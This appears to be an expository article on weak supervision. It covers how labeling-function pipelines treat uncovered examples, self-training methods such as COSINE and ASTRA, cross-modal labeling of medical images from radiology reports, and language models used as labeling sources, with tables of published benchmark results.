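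Dropping the uncovered reviews leaves 16 positive labels and 12 negative ones, so the end model predicts positive for the group. But dropping them also biases the model toward negative predictions, because a group must be more than 75% positive for its positive labels to outnumber its negative ones. A team that knows the true class balance can correct this by giving each positive label three times the weight of a negative one.

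Assigning uncovered examples to a default class does less harm when one class is rare and the rules find nearly all of its examples. Otherwise, as in the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, the default can be right for 96% of the uncovered examples and still mislabel half of all positives.

### Copying labels from similar examples

The simplest way to spread labels is to give each uncovered example the most common label among its nearest covered neighbors in a pretrained representation. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, say this can help if most uncovered examples are closer to correctly labeled examples than to wrongly labeled ones. They note that Chen and colleagues got good results from a label model that works this way. Label propagation repeats the step across a network of similar examples, so both correct and wrong labels can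 reach examples several links away from any covered one.

Another approach is to make the label model depend on the features. In *Data Consistency for Weakly Supervised Learning*, Arachie and Huang (2022) train a small neural network to label every training example from its features alone, so what it learns from covered examples carries over to uncovered ones. Training penalizes labels that violate limits on each labeling function's error rate, and otherwise keeps the labels close to majority vote.

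Arachie and Huang tested whether labeling the uncovered examples helps, using artificial data. Their ten labeling functions covered half the examples, and nine of the ten were near-copies of the first. An end model trained on the network's labels was 84.3% accurate with covered examples only and 86.7% accurate with the uncovered ones added. The test was favorable because each of the 200 features was related to the true class. On real text and images, they used only covered examples to compare their method with others, so those results don't show whether the extra labels help.

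### How COSINE retrains on its own labels

Self-training lets the end model label the uncovered examples. COSINE, which had the best averages in WRENCH, starts from majority-vote labels. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Model with Weak Supervision*, describe the following procedure:

1. **First fit.** RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, trains on the covered examples, with early stopping.
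2. **New pseudolabels.** The model predicts class probabilities for every training example, covered or not. COSINE squares each probability, divides it by the sum of the squares for that class in the current batch, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the classes have equal sums, a prediction of 80% positive becomes a pseudolabel of 94%. Dividing by the sums keeps a class that the model already favors from growing too fast.
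3. **Confidence threshold.** Each example gets a weight of 1 − *H* / log *C*, where *C* is the number of classes and *H* is the entropy of the new pseudolabel, a measure of its uncertainty. The weight is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty. The 94% pseudolabel has a weight of 0.68. A prediction of 60% becomes a pseudolabel of 69% and has a weight of only 0.11. With a threshold of 0.5, the second example stays out of training until the next update.
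4. **Reweighted training.** The remaining examples count in proportion to their weights. One additional penalty draws together the representations of examples with the same pseudolabel and separates the others. Another discourages extreme confidence.
5. **Repeating and stopping.** COSINE recomputes the pseudolabels after a set number of training steps and stops after a set number of updates.

The table compares the final model with the end model after the first fit. The task in TREC is to sort questions into six types, in WiC to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and in MIT-R to tag the words of restaurant searches. Scores are F1 for MIT-R and accuracy for the rest.

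| Dataset | Coverage | First fit | After self-training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 95.0% | 65.67 | 82.59 | +16.9 |
| IMDb | 87.5% | 83.58 | 90.54 | +7.0 |
| ChemProt | 85.9% | 51.34 | 54.36 | +3.0 |
| Yelp | 82.8% | 81.76 | 95.97 | +14.2 |
| WiC | 63.4% | 63.46 | 67.71 | +4.3 |
| AG News | 56.4% | 84.63 | 87.52 | +2.9 |
| MIT-R | 13.5% | 72.97 | 76.61 | +3.6 |

COSINE's two largest gains are on TREC and Yelp, where the rules cover most of the data. If the uncovered examples were responsible for the gains, the datasets with the lowest coverage should gain the most. COSINE also replaces the pseudolabels of covered examples, and much of its gain probably comes from correcting those.

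### How ASTRA combines rules, predictions and clean labels

ASTRA, the method of Karamanolakis and colleagues, starts with between 68 and 1,842 clean labels per dataset. The first end model trains on those alone and then labels the remaining examples. A second network, the teacher, combines the end model's predictions with the labeling functions' votes. It gives each source a weight between 0 and 1 on each example. If a source's weight is below 1, the teacher spreads the difference evenly across the classes.

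On an uncovered example, only the end model supplies a label. If it predicts 90% positive and has a weight of 0.5, the merged label is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% positive. ASTRA therefore weakens doubtful labels, while COSINE uses a threshold to remove them.

The teacher is trained to match the clean labels and to make its merged labels for the other examples as decisive as possible. The second goal favors sources that agree with one another. On uncovered examples, the end model is the only source, so the merged label is most decisive when the end model has full weight, even if its prediction is wrong, and only the clean labels counteract this.

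Next, the end model retrains on the merged labels and then on the clean ones. This cycle runs for at most 25 rounds and stops early if performance on validation data doesn't improve for three rounds in a row. The final model is the one from the best round.

ASTRA averaged 82.2 on the six datasets. A Snorkel pipeline that also trained on the clean labels averaged 76.2, and ordinary self-training, which used the clean labels but no rules, averaged 76.8. When Karamanolakis and colleagues kept only 10% of the rules for detecting spam in YouTube comments, ASTRA's lead over the Snorkel pipeline grew from 1.8 points to 19.

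However, the benefit was not consistently larger on datasets with lower coverage. Removing the end model's predictions from the teacher lowered ASTRA's score by 5.0 points on both MIT-R (14% coverage) and TREC (95%), but raised it by 0.5 points on the text-message spam data (40%).

### Which parts of self-training matter

COSINE and ASTRA each change several things at once, so their scores don't show how much the uncovered examples contributed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-supervised Learning for Programmatic Weak Supervision*, separated three choices and tested every combination of them:

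- **Thresholding** discards doubtful pseudolabels. The test can be the label model's confidence or disagreement with the labels of similar examples.
- **Semi-supervised learning** also trains on examples without a pseudolabel, both the uncovered ones and those that thresholding has stripped of their labels. Self-training is one way to do this, and consistency regularization is another.
- **Relabeling** replaces the pseudolabels of covered examples with new ones based on the end model's predictions.

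The table shows the results with MeTaL as the label model and RoBERTa as the end model. For each row, Li and colleagues used clean validation data to choose the best version of each ingredient. The six datasets in the first column of scores are IMDb, Yelp, YouTube, AG News, TREC and ChemProt. The rules cover at least 69% of the examples in each of these datasets, compared with 26% in Spouses.

| Ingredients | Average accuracy, six datasets | F1 on Spouses |
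|---|---|---|
| None (standard pipeline) | 80.5 | 21.5 |
| Thresholding | 82.6 | 26.3 |
| Semi-supervised learning | 82.0 | 34.3 |
| Relabeling | 82.5 | 33.2 |
| Thresholding and semi-supervised learning | 83.4 | 52.9 |
| Thresholding and relabeling | 84.1 | 23.6 |
| Semi-supervised learning and relabeling | 82.8 | 36.5 |
| All three | 84.5 | 53.1 |
| Clean labels instead of pseudolabels | 94.3 | not available |

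On the six datasets, thresholding and relabeling achieved 90% of the gain from all three ingredients without using any uncovered examples. On Spouses, adding semi-supervised learning to these two more than doubled the score, which is far more than the variation of several points between runs can explain.

Thresholding was the most consistently useful component, and a simple confidence threshold did about as well as the neighbor-based one on every dataset except ChemProt. With RoBERTa, the semi-supervised methods mostly performed alike. With a small neural network as the end model, uncovered examples mattered more, and thresholding and relabeling achieved only about two-thirds of the full gain.

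### When uncovered examples help

To find out why uncovered examples added so little, Li and colleagues trained end models with clean labels, once on all training examples and once on only the covered ones. On the six datasets, leaving out the uncovered examples lowered scores by less than 2.5 points, so even perfect labels for them would have added very little.

They then lowered the coverage by using fewer rules or generating new ones. They also wrote rules for two new tasks, classifying requests to a voice assistant into 18 kinds and banking questions into 77. On these two tasks, two relation-extraction datasets and three tabular datasets, the end model trained on clean labels for covered examples got much worse as coverage fell. Semi-supervised learning helped on the same datasets, beating relabeling by up to 16 points. On the tabular data, 20 rules with semi-supervised learning did as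 well as 40 without it.

On IMDb, Yelp and AG News, by contrast, training with clean labels on only the covered examples came within two points of training with clean labels on all examples, even with coverage of only 10% to 20%. Semi-supervised learning had no advantage over relabeling on these datasets, so low coverage matters only if the covered examples don't represent the rest.

Li and colleagues found further support for this on the text datasets by training on random samples with clean labels, each the same size as a covered set. Where the covered set gave poor results, the random sample usually gave much better ones, so the main problem was which examples the rules covered rather than how few.

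The semi-supervised methods helped even though labels from keyword rules are never missing at random. Most such methods assume that labels are missing at random, and *Weakly Supervised Learning Creates a Fusion of Modeling Cultures* (2021) warns that they can do worse than training on the labeled examples alone if that assumption is wrong. However, Li and colleagues used true labels to pick the most accurate rules for their low-coverage tests. Rules that a team writes without that information may give the end model a worse start.

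### Training on fewer covered examples

In their 2022 paper, Lang and colleagues instead drop some covered examples along with the uncovered ones. They link each covered example to its 20 nearest neighbors in a pretrained representation and count how many have a different pseudolabel, giving closer neighbors more weight. They then compare this weighted count with the count expected by chance.

For example, if half of all pseudolabels are positive and all neighbors have equal weight, an average of 10 of a review's 20 neighbors would have a different pseudolabel from the review by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.2. A review with three differing neighbors scores (3 − 10) / 2.2 = −3.1, and one with 14 scores +1.8. The method, called the cut statistic, ranks examples by this score and keeps only the chosen share with the lowest scores.

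Lang and colleagues tested the method with five label models, two end models and seven datasets. Accuracy rose in 61 of the 70 combinations. The average gain over all 70 was 3.7 points, and the largest was 19. They used clean validation data to choose what share of the training examples to keep, and 100 validation examples were enough. Without validation data, keeping 60% gave a median gain of 1.7 points.

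Discarding labels costs training data, and a theorem in the same paper describes the trade-off. Let *a* be the share of positive pseudolabels that are wrong, *b* the share of negative ones that are wrong, and *n* the number of training examples in the class with fewer pseudolabels. The bound on the end model's extra error is then proportional to

1 / [(1 − *a* − *b*) · √*n*].

If selection lowers both error shares from 20% to 10%, the first factor rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the bound improves as long as at least (0.6 / 0.8)² = 56% of the smaller class remains. Selection that removes mostly one class can therefore do harm even if the remaining labels are accurate. The theorem assumes that, within each class, the rules' mistakes are unrelated to the end model's features, so the 56% is only an illustration for keyword rules.

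Replacing suspect labels with the neighbors' majority label, instead of discarding them, mostly failed. Near the boundary between two classes, most of the neighbors may have wrong labels too. Relabeling did help Li and colleagues, but they relabeled with a trained end model.

One group gained by using fewer examples and the other, on some datasets, by using more. These findings are compatible because wrong labels do more damage than missing ones on most benchmarks. The covered examples already represent the rest fairly well, so a team can discard many covered examples with little loss and gains little by adding uncovered ones. With majority vote and RoBERTa, the cut statistic raised the average over the seven datasets from 81.3 to 84.3. COSINE, which also uses the uncovered examples, reached 84.5.

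Discarding labels can't correct for rules that cover an unrepresentative part of the data, but it can improve the labels that self-training starts from. On Spouses, combining thresholding with semi-supervised learning worked far better than using either alone. Lang and colleagues also added the cut statistic to ASTRA, keeping 60% of the labels in the first round and 10 percentage points more in each later round. With the smallest sets of clean labels, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 91.1% on SemEval, a relation-extraction dataset, and from 65.6% to 67.4% on TREC.

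A team can therefore start by discarding doubtful pseudolabels and then try relabeling. Uncovered examples are worth adding if coverage is below about 35%, the range in which Li and colleagues found semi-supervised learning consistently worth trying. A team also has reason to add them if the end model does much worse on uncovered validation examples than on covered ones, although the uncovered ones may simply be harder.

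### Signs that retraining is amplifying errors

Self-training can make a wrong prediction more confident without any new evidence. In COSINE's second step, with equal class sums, a prediction of 70% becomes a pseudolabel of 84%. If the end model learns to predict 84%, the next update produces 97%. COSINE's penalty on extreme confidence slows this down, but an increase in confidence still isn't evidence that the model has become more accurate.

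ASTRA's teacher can pass on mistakes too. For the question "What is Australia's national flower?", the end model wrongly predicted that the answer would be a description. The teacher gave that prediction full weight, so the mistake became a training label for the next round.

The most direct check on self-training is to measure accuracy on clean validation examples after every round, separately for covered and uncovered examples. When Yu and colleagues removed the reweighting from COSINE, accuracy on TREC rose at first and then fell rapidly, so evaluating only the final model would have missed a better earlier one. How long the model trains before self-training also matters, because self-training could not repair a model that had already learned the wrong labels.

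A small validation set may miss a gradual decline. With 100 examples and 85% accuracy, the standard error is 3.6 points. It is more informative to hand-label a random sample of about 50 training examples whose predicted class changed between two rounds. In a two-class task, if fewer than half of the changes are corrections, the last round made the model worse on those data.

A team can check for some warning signs without clean labels. If the share of examples that the model classifies as positive keeps rising or keeps falling, self-training may be reinforcing an early bias, such as one caused by uneven coverage. The team can also leave one reasonably accurate labeling function out of training and track how often the end model agrees with it. If agreement falls over several rounds, the team should go back to an earlier model and check a sample of the disagreements by hand.

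## Rules that read one kind of data and models that read another

In the film-review pipelines, a team can run its labeling functions and its end model on the same new review and see which does better. That comparison isn't possible in some medical projects, where the rules read text and the model reads images. A hospital's archive holds X-rays together with radiologists' reports on them, and rules are much easier to write for the words of a report than for the pixels of an image. The team therefore runs its rules on the reports, gives each X-ray the label of its report, and trains an image classifier on the X-rays alone. Researchers call this cross-modal weak supervision, a modality being a kind of data, such as text or images. A new X-ray has no report yet, so the rules can't label it.

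Every new X-ray is uncovered, so beating the rules at prediction time would only mean doing better than a guess. Other comparisons are still possible:

- Score the rules and the image model on archived X-rays that do have a report. The rules have a large advantage here, because a radiologist has already interpreted the image. An image model that still does better has corrected some of their mistakes, but one that does worse may be perfectly useful.
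- Train the same image model on hand labels for the same X-rays. The difference is the price of using pseudolabels.
- Train it on fewer hand labels, and find out how many it takes to overtake the pseudolabels.
- Train it on majority vote's labels and on another label model's, to see whether the merging method matters.

### Why mistakes are harder to copy

*Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* (Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule that labels a report abnormal if it contains a word starting with "pneumo", such as "pneumonia" or "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). The rule would also fire on "No pneumothorax". A text classifier could copy that mistake by giving such words a large weight, as the bag-of-words model did with "incredible".

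An image classifier has no access to the radiologist's words. When its training data includes a healthy chest labeled abnormal and many similar chests labeled normal, it can reproduce the mistake only if something in the image predicts that the radiologist would write the phrase that triggered the wrong label. A chest tube can be such a clue, because it is visible on the X-ray and gives radiologists more reason to rule out a collapsed lung.

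### The co-training argument

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, worked out when one kind of data can supply labels for another. They studied university web pages, which have two separate descriptions, or views, in the words on the page and the words in links pointing to it. In co-training, each view has its own classifier, and both classifiers add labeled pages to a shared training set. With reports and X-rays, labels go only from the reports to the images.

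The argument assumes that each view is enough by itself to determine the class. It also assumes that the views are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the class, seeing one view does not help us predict the other. Among X-rays that show a collapsed lung, for example, the wording of the report must be unrelated to how the image looks.

If that is true, a rule's mistakes are effectively random for the image classifier. The rule still makes the same mistake on every report with the same wording, but the affected images look no different from others of their class. A large dataset can average out such mistakes.

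Let *r* be the share of true positives that the rule labels negative, and *f* the share of true negatives that it labels positive. An ideal image classifier trained on these labels predicts a probability of

*f* + (1 − *r* − *f*) · (true probability that the image is positive).

This rises with the true probability as long as *r* + *f* is below 1, so the classifier ranks images in the right order. The rule meets that condition if it labels positive images positive more often than it does negative images. Blum and Mitchell proved that such a rule and enough unlabeled data can then produce a classifier of any desired accuracy, provided some algorithm can learn the class from the second view despite random label errors.

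Suppose 10% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, and a rule labels 5% of the reports positive and is right on 60% of those. The rule finds only 30% of the cases, so *r* is 0.7, and *f* is about 0.02. The ideal classifier gives an obvious case a probability of 0.30 and an obviously healthy chest 0.02. It ranks the images perfectly but, with the usual cutoff of 0.5, would label them all healthy. Blum and Mitchell's proof solves this by switching labels at random until both classes have the same error rate. Here, switching 40% of the negative labels to positive would leave 42% of each class mislabeled, and a cutoff of 0.5 would work. Lowering the cutoff to 0.16 is simpler and has the same effect, but choosing that cutoff requires some clean labels.

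Blum and Mitchell started with 12 hand-labeled pages and looked for course home pages in a collection of 1,051 web pages. Co-training reduced the error of a classifier that used both views from 11.1% to 5.0%. The error of the page-word classifier fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but that of the link-word classifier fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, possibly because links contain so few words.

They also doubted their own assumption, because it implied that one barely useful rule would be enough to get a nearly perfect classifier. The later expansion condition of Lang and colleagues is a weaker assumption.

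### When the image predicts the mistake

Radiology almost inevitably violates the independence assumption, because the report describes the image. Radiologists state a large lung collapse plainly but may write "cannot exclude pneumothorax" for a faint one. A rule that ignores hedged phrases therefore misses mostly faint cases, and the image classifier can learn to label faint cases as healthy.

Differences between hospitals or scanner types can cause more classifier errors, because they can affect both the report and the image. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 are abnormal. Hospital A's report template has a line headed "Pneumothorax", so the "pneumo" rule labels all 1,000 of its X-rays abnormal. At hospital B, the rule makes no mistakes. If the two hospitals' scanners produce visibly different images, a classifier fits its training labels best by labeling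 every X-ray from A abnormal, which repeats all 800 of the rule's mistakes.

The usual score for such classifiers is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. A classifier that is perfect on B's images but calls all of A's abnormal has an AUC of 75 over both hospitals, and more data from the same hospitals won't raise it. It would score 100 if tested only on B's images. A simple check is to compare the share of positive pseudolabels across hospitals and scanners. Here the share would be 100% for A and 20% for B.

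### Snorkel's X-rays and tweets

In 2017, Ratner and colleagues wrote 18 rules for the reports that accompany 3,851 public chest X-rays. They merged the rules' outputs into pseudolabels and used these to train an image network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, to detect abnormal X-rays. The network reached an AUC of 72.0, compared with 76.2 for the same network trained on hand labels. With 385 test images, each score has a standard error of nearly three points. Ratner and colleagues gave no score for the rules, so it is unclear whether the network was better or worse than its pseudolabels.

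Ratner and colleagues also classed their crowd task, grading weather tweets, as cross-modal. A text classifier trained on the crowd workers' merged answers was 65.6% accurate, compared with 68.8% for one trained on hand labels. The test set had only 64 tweets, as they noted in 2019, so the scores correspond to 42 and 44 correct answers. The 3.1-point gain from weighting the workers' votes also corresponds to two tweets.

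The crowd task resembles the X-ray task in that a new tweet has no votes unless someone pays for them. But the workers read the same text as the classifier, so if a sarcastic phrase misled them, the classifier can learn the same mistake from it.

### Four kinds of medical data

Dunnmon and colleagues made a much larger comparison. For each of four tasks, clinicians spent less than eight hours writing rules for the reports. Hand-labeling the 50,000 chest X-rays would take about 1,360 hours at the typical reading time of 98 seconds per image. The last column of the table compares each resulting model with one trained on hand labels for all the same examples, except where noted.

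| Task | Training examples | Rules | Source of the hand labels used for training | Test set | Pseudolabels compared with hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 50,000 | 20 | one radiologist, during routine work | 533 images | no significant difference |
| Abnormal knee X-rays | 30,000 | 18 | one radiologist, during routine work | 356 exams | several points better |
| Bleeding on head CT scans | 4,000 | 7 | one person reading each report | about 170 scans | no significant difference |
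| Seizure onset in EEG (brain-wave) recordings | 30,000 | 11 | EEG technicians | about 1,250 clips | no significant difference from a tenth of the hand labels |

On average, the models trained on pseudolabels scored within 1.75 AUC points of those trained on all the hand labels and 10.25 points above those trained on a tenth of those labels. For EEG, however, the rules were only about as useful as 3,000 hand labels.

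The head CT result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 39 of the 340 scans available for development and testing showed bleeding, so each test set had about 20 positive scans, too few to rule out a sizable difference. The hand labels also came from the reports, so the comparison shows that seven rules can replace a person reading the same text, but it doesn't show that they can replace a radiologist reading the scans.

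The knee result suggests that the hand labels also contained mistakes, since both sets of labels trained the same network. A single radiologist had assigned the hand labels during routine work, and each exam's label applied to every image in it, including those that showed nothing wrong.

A report often describes much more than one training example. An EEG report covers a whole recording, but the end model classifies 12-second clips. To find the clips with seizures, Dunnmon and colleagues trained a separate small classifier on hand-labeled clips, so clean labels helped create the training set.

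On the two X-ray tasks, the rules were accurate but left many reports unlabeled. Dunnmon and colleagues therefore trained a text network on the merged labels and used it to relabel all the reports before training the image model. The text network is an end model in the usual sense, since it reads the same reports as the rules. For chest X-rays, this step raised the image model's AUC by about 4 points, and it made little difference whether the text network was trained on labels from majority vote or from a weighted label model. For knee X-rays, weighting the votes added 2 points, which could be chance. The text network added another 4 points, but only when it was trained on the weighted labels.

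Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2019) reported averages of 3.75 and 8.50 points in a preprint with the same title, before they added the text network. The later figures of 1.75 and 10.25 replace those averages.

The published scores for the rules and the image models aren't directly comparable. Dunnmon and colleagues scored the text labels on the development set, which the clinicians had consulted while writing the rules, but scored the image models on the test set. All the data came from one hospital, so the study can't show whether the models would work elsewhere.

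### Heart-valve rules that read the same scan

Some medical imaging projects that use labeling functions are not cross-modal. Fries, Varma and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly supervised classification of aortic valve malformations using unlabeled cardiac MRI sequences*, trained a network to find aortic valves with two leaflets instead of three. Their five rules use measurements such as the area, perimeter and brightness of the valve region. Software computes these from the same series of MRI images that the network receives. The rules could therefore run on a new patient's scan, and the network could in principle learn to measure area or perimeter from the pixels and copy a rule's mistakes.

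Fries and colleagues scored the rules on single frames and the network on whole patients, so the best rule's F1 of 27.7 can't be compared directly with the network's score. Their main baseline was the same network trained on 106 hand-labeled patients, only six of whom had the malformation. It had an F1 of 37.8, compared with 61.4 for the network trained on pseudolabels for 4,239 patients.

The test set had 90 patients, three of whom had the malformation, and each score is an average over five training runs. The rise in recall from 53.3% to 60.0% therefore represents one more detection across the five runs, nine instead of eight out of a possible 15. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, as precision rose from 30.7% to 70.0%. The published confidence intervals measure variation between training runs and don't account for the small number of patients.

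The network looked less accurate in a check on 9,230 other patients. It flagged 570 (6.2%), although the malformation occurs in only 0.5% to 2% of people. A cardiologist reviewed 100 flagged scans and found the malformation in 28, other valve problems in 47, and image or blood-flow artifacts in 25. The flagged patients had 1.8 times the risk of a major cardiac event, but other valve disease could explain much of the added risk.

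### From text posts to images at Google

Google needed to extend classifiers for text posts to images, but had no matched pairs of posts and images. Suri, Chanda and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Organizational Resources to Adapt Models to New Data Modalities*, connected the two through features that Google's existing services can compute for both, such as the topic of a post. They had millions of hand-labeled text posts, so they could search automatically for feature values much more common in one class than in the other. They used these values as labeling functions for the images. They also copied labels from text posts to images with similar features.

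The table gives results for five tasks. The scores summarize precision and recall over all cutoffs, relative to a model that was trained on hand-labeled images and takes only pretrained image features as input.

| Task | Positive images | Text model applied to images | Image model trained on pseudolabels | Trained on both text and images | Hand-labeled images needed to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
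| 1 | 4.1% | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.52 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 9.3% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.43 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 3.2% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 0.9% | 1.74 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 6.9% | 1.67 | 2.03 | 2.42 | 750,000 |

Training on pseudolabels for about 7 million images worked better than applying the text model directly, even though that model had learned from 18 to 26 million hand-labeled posts. The best model used both the pseudolabels and the hand-labeled posts, so it still relied on many hand labels. The last column shows how much the value of pseudolabels depends on the task. For tasks 3 and 4, only a few thousand hand-labeled images would be needed to do better.

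Copying the rules is easier here than with X-rays because the image model receives all the features the rules use, except two that are unavailable when the model runs. It can therefore learn the rules directly.

### Reports labeled by language models

Keyword rules are one way to label reports, and language models are another. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026) notes that rule-based labels for ChestXray14, a public X-ray dataset, proved much less accurate than first reported. In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, Abdullah and Kim (2025) compared a language model with two older labelers on 687 reports that radiologists had labeled. Their comparison tested the labels, but not an image model trained on them.

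Other researchers go on to train the image model. In *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o sorts chest X-ray reports into "diseased" and "no disease". In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* (2025), GPT-4o marks each finding in reports on collarbone, elbow and thumb X-rays as true, false or uncertain.

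The two projects turn uncertain findings into training labels differently. The chest X-ray project counts "possible" and "cannot exclude" as diseased, while the other project trains one image model with uncertain findings counted as true and another with them counted as false. If 30 of 100 reports that mention a possible fracture are about real fractures, counting them all as true creates 70 false positives, and counting them all as false misses 30 fractures. A soft pseudolabel of 0.3 would avoid both extremes, but the team would need to check a sample by hand to estimate that figure. Radiologists presumably hedge most when an image is hard to read, so with either hard label, many of the errors would fall on images that look alike, and an image model can learn such errors.

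## Language models as labeling sources

Language models can supply labels for many tasks besides radiology. A model can write labeling functions as code, which run without the model. It can also answer a set of questions about each example, with each question serving as a labeling function. Or it can label each example directly, so there are no votes to merge.

### Rules written by a language model

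Generated rules are cheap because the language model is needed only to write them. *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023), which introduced a rule generator called DataSculpt, notes that providers charge by the amount of text, so having the model label every example in a large dataset would cost much more.

Labeling rules written by language models abstain when nothing matches, and they miss the same kinds of cases as hand-written rules. For Yelp reviews, the rule generator ALCHEMIST produced a rule that looked for phrases such as "amazing" and "rude staff". The rule abstained on a complaint that a business had closed to the public but still posted opening hours, because the review contained none of the phrases.

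EXPONA, the system described in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, fills such gaps by adding small classifiers to the keyword rules that GPT-4.1 writes. The classifiers are trained on a hand-labeled sample of about 1.5% of the data and abstain when their confidence is low. EXPONA discards the labeling functions that do badly on the sample, uses Snorkel to merge the rest, and trains a small neural network as the end model.

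The paper reports relative F1 gains of up to 46% for EXPONA's end model over end models trained on other generators' rules. But EXPONA's end model outperformed its own merged labels on only two of 11 datasets. The published scores allow the same comparison for the other two generators.

| Rule generator | Merged labels, average F1 | End model, average F1 | Datasets where the end model is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
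| DataSculpt | 60.0 | 62.0 | 7 of 11 |
| ALCHEMIST | 71.0 | 70.4 | 6 of 11 |
| EXPONA | 80.5 | 76.9 | 2 of 11 |

The end model added less when the labels were better. EXPONA's sources include classifiers that are probably about as capable as its end model, which leaves the end model little to correct. The comparison is rough because the labels were scored on the data that the rules annotated, while the end models were scored on a separate test set. The label scores also exclude uncovered examples, which favors DataSculpt's and ALCHEMIST's labels.

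*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people and a language model write labeling rules together without code. A user groups phrases such as "agree with" and "trust" under "support", then specifies that a negation followed by a support phrase means "against". The language model suggests more phrases, new rules and corrections to individual labels. In a study with 36 participants, DALL users reached 85% label accuracy on 10,000 tweets faster than people using Snorkel or labeling by hand, and faster than GPT-3.5 Turbo working alone. The study didn't test an end model, so it provides no evidence that one would outperform the labels.

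### Prompts as labeling functions

A prompt can express a rule that is hard to write as code. *Language Models in the Loop* (Smith, Fries and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Does the following comment ask the reader to do something?" for detecting spam. "Yes" counts as a vote for spam, and any other answer counts as an abstention, because a comment that makes no request could be spam or harmless.

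Every prompt has to run on every training example. For the text-message spam data, with 73 rules and 4,571 messages, that means about 334,000 queries.

Prompts usually label more examples than the corresponding code rules and produce more false positives. A code rule that searched YouTube comments for "check out" had a precision of 100% and a recall of 45%. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model whether each comment contained those words, precision was 76% and recall was 58%, because the model also output "yes" for comments with a similar meaning. Some smaller models gave the same answer to a prompt for every example, which makes the prompt useless as a labeling function.

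Smith and colleagues translated the WRENCH rules for three tasks into prompts for T0++, an open language model. The table shows the scores of RoBERTa end models trained on each kind of label.

| Task | Original code rules | One direct question | Rules as prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam (accuracy) | 94.9 | 58.7 | 92.0 |
| Text-message spam (F1) | 92.4 | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Spouses (F1) | 37.9 | 41.5 | 62.9 |

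The paper reports that prompted rules beat code rules by an average of 7.1 points, but all of that gain comes from the Spouses dataset. It also describes its method as much better than "directly prompting the model", though the direct-question column shows the performance of an end model trained on the answers to one prompt, not the accuracy of the answers themselves. The experiment therefore compares two sets of training labels and doesn't show whether either end model outperformed the labels it was trained on. With three smaller GPT-3 models, the prompted rules beat the direct question in only five of nine comparisons.

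### A label for every example

Asking a language model for the class takes one query per example, which is now very cheap for short texts. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) paid about 4 cents per 1,000 posts for labels from Llama-3.3-70B. EXPONA's rules cost between 0.5 and 13 cents per 1,000 examples, so cost is no longer a strong reason to prefer generated rules for short texts.

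A language model asked to assign a class usually assigns one, even when unsure. Kurniawan and colleagues told their model to answer "irrelevant" when in doubt, which turns doubtful posts into negative training examples. A team can instead allow "unsure" as an answer and treat it as an abstention.

The errors often occur because the prompt doesn't match the intended definition of the class. The prompt in the cybersecurity study specified named, specific threats. On an older dataset that defined "threat" differently, the three language models tested found only 39% to 63% of the positives. A model can also miss many positives on one task and flag too many examples on a similar one. In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026), Llama-3-8B found only 36 of 65 posts expressing suicidal thoughts, with two false alarms. On a second mental-health task, it found 98% of the positives,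 but only 28% of the posts it flagged were correct.

### What a gain means when the labeler is strong

Much of an end model's usual advantage over keyword rules comes from labeling the many examples they miss. A language model can label every training and new example, so an end model can outperform it only by correcting its mistakes. That is harder when the language model interprets text better than the end model does. A small end model that only matches its labeler may still be useful because it is cheaper to run.

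Scoring both models against human labels on the same examples is still the test for a true gain, but a study should also count the examples that only one model gets right. If there are 20 such examples among 400 test posts and the end model is right on 14, its accuracy is two points higher. But if the two models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

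An end model's agreement with the language model that labeled its training data can't show that it is more accurate than the language model. Suppose the language model is right on 90 of 100 examples. An end model that corrects five of the ten mistakes and changes nothing else is 95% accurate and agrees with the language model on 95% of examples. An exact copy of the language model would have 100% agreement but only 90% accuracy. *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (2026) compares versions of a small model only by their agreement with the language model, which reached 76.5% in one version, so its scores don't show whether the small model corrected any of the language model's mistakes.

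The clearest gain comes from Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*. They labeled six text datasets with GPT-3.5, trained a RoBERTa model on the labels and scored both on the same test sets. (For the medical abstracts, they used a biomedical version of RoBERTa.)

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | End model | End model with candidate labels | Same model, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
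| TREC | 77.2 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 97.8 |
| Medical abstracts | 63.4 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| DBpedia | 95.4 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| AG News | 88.1 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 92.3 |
| RCT | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 84.5 |
| Banking | 68.9 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 93.3 |

The ordinary end model was more accurate than its labels on all six datasets, by an average of 2.0 points. On the training examples, it was 2.2 points more accurate than GPT-3.5, which is pseudolabel correction because every training example had a label.

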